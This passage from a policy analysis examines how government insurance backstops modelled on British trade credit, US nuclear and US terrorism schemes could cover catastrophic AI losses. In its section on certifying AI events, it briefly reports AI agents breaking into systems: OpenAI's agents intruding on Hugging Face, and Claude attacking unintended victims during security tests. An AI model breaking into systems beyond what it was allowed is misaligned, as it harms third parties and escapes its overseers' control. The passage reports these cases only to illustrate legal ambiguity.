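| If the insurer wanted to withdraw entirely | It could, and the top-up ended | It had promised not to because of Covid-19 |
| First loss | Insurer | Shared, with 90% for the government |
| Cover supported | £18.6 million in total | About £120 billion at any time |
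| Government's payments on claims | £81,000 | £44 million by March 2022 |

The 2020 design was clearly better at reaching suppliers, but it is much less clear that it would have kept cover available through a crisis like that of 2008. In 2020 the government was also paying wages and guaranteeing loans, and 83% of the policyholders surveyed had used the furlough scheme. Few buyers failed, so insurers had less reason to withdraw and the government had few claims to pay.

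France is a slightly fairer comparison because it faced the same pandemic. Its 2020 scheme included government guarantees for buyers that insurers did not want to cover, much like Britain's 2009 scheme. Insurers told the evaluators that the French scheme worked less well than Britain's pandemic scheme. But insurers would naturally prefer a scheme that takes on 90% of their claims, and nobody seems to have compared the two using data on cover.

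An AI version of the 2020 scheme would work only if insurers still had AI cover to maintain. In 2020, insurers could maintain cover during months of negotiation because the trade credit policies already existed. If most liability policies excluded AI before a disaster, reinsuring them would not help uninsured deployers.

### The American scheme for nuclear accidents

The United States has had a permanent arrangement for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It pays victims in layers:

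1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays first.
2. If claims exceed that, the operators of all the country's reactors share the rest. Each pays up to about $158 million per reactor for one accident, with a possible 5% surcharge, but no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.
3. The operators' liability stops when both layers are used up, at roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it has not set money aside.

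A $5 billion accident would use up the private insurance and leave the operators to pay $4.5 billion. With about 95 reactors, that is $47 million per reactor, which they could pay over two years. A $16 billion accident would take them more than six years to pay for at the annual limit.

Operators cannot withdraw from the second layer as an insurer can leave the market, because they must pay as a condition of their licences. This arrangement also gives each operator a financial interest in how the others run their plants. No accident has yet required the second layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the private insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer.

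The Act also makes it easier for victims to recover compensation. Claims are paid from the same pool of money regardless of who caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out whether to sue the operator or the company that built the reactor. For an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also give up most of their legal defences, and victims do not have to prove fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides which accidents qualify. It decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify, although it was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power.

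### The American scheme for terrorism

Congress created a different kind of scheme in 2002, after reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover following the September 2001 attacks. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most commercial property and liability policies, on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. The government shares the cost of a large attack and charges nothing in advance.

Suppose an attack costs one insurer $700 million, and the insurer earned $1 billion of premiums the year before in the types of insurance that the scheme includes. Under the terms in force until the end of 2027, the scheme would work as follows:

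1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the homeland security secretary and the attorney general. Insured losses must exceed $5 million.
2. The government pays only if the whole industry's losses from certified attacks that year exceed $200 million.
3. The insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its earlier premiums, or $200 million.
4. The government pays 80% of the other $500 million, which is $400 million. The insurer pays the remaining $100 million.
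5. The Treasury recovers the money through surcharges on commercial policyholders. Unless the industry's losses run to tens of billions of dollars, it must collect 140% of what it paid, or $560 million here.

The government and insurers together pay no more than $100 billion for one year's attacks.

The duty to offer cover is the most useful part of this scheme for AI, because it stops insurers from withdrawing cover as they did after the 2001 attacks. A reinsurance promise alone would let an insurer accept the government's help with old claims and exclude the risk from new policies. However, since 2005 the scheme has left out most professional liability insurance, which would often cover claims over wrong advice from an AI model.

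The Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which few people doubted was terrorism. Certification can affect whether a customer's policy pays as well as whether the government does, because some exclusions apply only to certified attacks. An official may therefore have good reasons to avoid a decision.

### Proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear model for developers of the most advanced AI. They would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove fault, and only the developer would be liable, up to a cap. Developers would also have to buy insurance. Trout argues that the companies most likely to lead the industry are those that most underestimate its risks, and that premiums would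 make them pay for those risks in advance.

Making only the developer liable would help deployers keep their cover. If one model's flaw harmed patients at 200 hospitals, the hospitals' insurers would owe nothing for those claims and would have less reason to add exclusions. But a hospital might then check the model's work less carefully. Trout replies that developers are usually better placed to prevent harm, especially as models act more independently.

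CSIS also prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism one. It cites a report by authors from insurers, brokers and AI developers that outlines about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, with the federal government backing both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare this backstop now but not use it until an incident database shows which losses private insurers can't cover.

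A pool of that size would strain AI developers much more than the nuclear scheme strains reactor operators. Five developers sharing $20 billion would owe $4 billion each, about 25 times the maximum for one reactor. They might also all be in trouble at once, which is also the main weakness of a mutual. The federal layer would therefore matter more for AI than for nuclear power, where Congress has not promised a specific sum.

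The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, focuses on liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could shift losses from deployers' insurers to developers, many of which have far more cash than insurance. But making developers liable would not by itself provide them with insurance, and it could make insurers even more reluctant to cover them.

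China has intervened more directly. In March 2026 four government bodies named AI a priority for specialised insurance and for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells a policy for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. The plan's stated purpose is to speed up the use of new technology, so it gives little indication of whether cover would survive a wave of claims.

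### Who decides that an AI event has happened

Each American proposal needs somebody to decide whether an AI failure qualifies, but the failure might have no clear beginning or agreed cause. By contrast, an unpaid invoice is enough to trigger a payment in trade credit insurance, and a nuclear accident has a known site and a licensed operator.

| Proposal | What someone must decide | Who might decide |
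|---|---|---|
| Trout's liability rule | Whether the event caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe | A regulator or a court |
| CSIS's backstop | Whether a defined kind of model failure caused losses above a threshold | An official named in the law |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Whether the model's action was unintended | Probably a court |

Trout suggests criteria including the amount of damage, the technical cause and whether the event affected critical infrastructure. The phrase "easily could have" is the hardest part to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI and its critics would call experts who disagree about whether they easily could have caused one.

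The word "unintended" would cause similar arguments. When Claude broke into systems during security tests, for example, Anthropic had intended it to carry out attacks, but not against those victims. A court could reasonably decide either way, although a judge who considered the harm from the victims' side would probably call it unintended.

CSIS wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure would trigger government backing, how large the losses must be and which authority certifies them. That would prevent some disputes, but losses can take a long time to reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion, a hidden flaw starts causing harm in January 2028, and claims pass $1 billion in the middle of 2029. Every annual policy in force when the harm began would have expired by then. An insurer deciding in late 2028 whether to renew would not know whether the government would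 share its losses, so it might leave the market anyway.

An official could certify the event earlier, based on a technical finding that many deployers' losses came from one model. But the evidence would often be in the developer's logs, and a developer that faced billions in liability after certification would have little reason to help establish the finding.

Under the British scheme of 2020, the government reinsured every eligible claim from a fixed date, whatever had caused the buyer to fail, so the scheme needed no certification. A similar scheme for AI could pay a fixed share of every AI claim under participating insurers' policies if the insurers promised to renew without AI exclusions. Insurers would know from the first day that they had support, even if nobody could explain the failure.

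If the government reinsured only AI claims, someone would have to decide whether each claim involved AI, and insurers would have a reason to say that it did. The government could avoid this by reinsuring whole liability policies, but it would then also pay for claims unrelated to AI, such as a customer slipping on a wet floor, and for ordinary AI errors, which private insurers can probably handle. Reinsuring whole policies therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure that the government prepares in advance and starts when insurers begin to withdraw.

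### Moral hazard, subsidy and crowding out

People may take less care when they know somebody else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. The usual answer is to leave each party with part of the loss. In 2020 insurers noticed no significant change in how risky their clients were, and officials found no fraud. This is only mildly reassuring, because few buyers failed for any reason. One insurer said it would have supported insurers keeping more of the risk and more of the premiums, to give them better incentives.

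For AI, the developer's incentives matter more than the insurer's, because the developer decides how carefully to train and test a model. A liability cap could weaken those incentives. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap set well above what developers could afford, combined with compulsory insurance, would make them pay more than they do now. This was easier to arrange in 2024, because the largest developers now have so much cash that compulsory insurance could cover only a small part of such a cap.

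A government promise is also worth money even if the government never pays. If there were a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion AI disaster and developers' liability were capped at $20 billion, being spared the other $30 billion would be worth $300 million a year to them. Victims or taxpayers would bear that cost. Carrying the risk has a cost even if no catastrophe happens, though CSIS argues that its backstop would then cost nothing. The government could charge for the promise, as Britain did in 2020 by taking the premiums.

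CSIS reports a warning from industry authors that the terrorism scheme is in practice a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. Recovering 140% of the payments does not fully answer the subsidy complaint, because the surcharge falls on commercial policyholders generally, including those with little risk of an attack, and comes only after one has happened. A similar surcharge for AI would make a bakery help pay for a developer's mistake. The nuclear scheme is fairer in this respect because the companies that create the risk also fund the second layer.

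The remaining objection is that public cover could stop a private market from developing. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that a backstop for extreme losses would not compete with that market.

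Past schemes suggest that the price and end date of government cover strongly affect whether private insurers take the risk back. Cheap government cover kept US airlines away from private war-risk insurers for 13 years. In Britain, trade credit insurers were ready to take back the whole risk after 15 months, partly because the government was keeping their premiums. The Association of British Insurers nevertheless worries that the scheme has encouraged businesses to ask for help when the market does not need it. Hospitality companies had already done so when the evaluators interviewed the association's staff.
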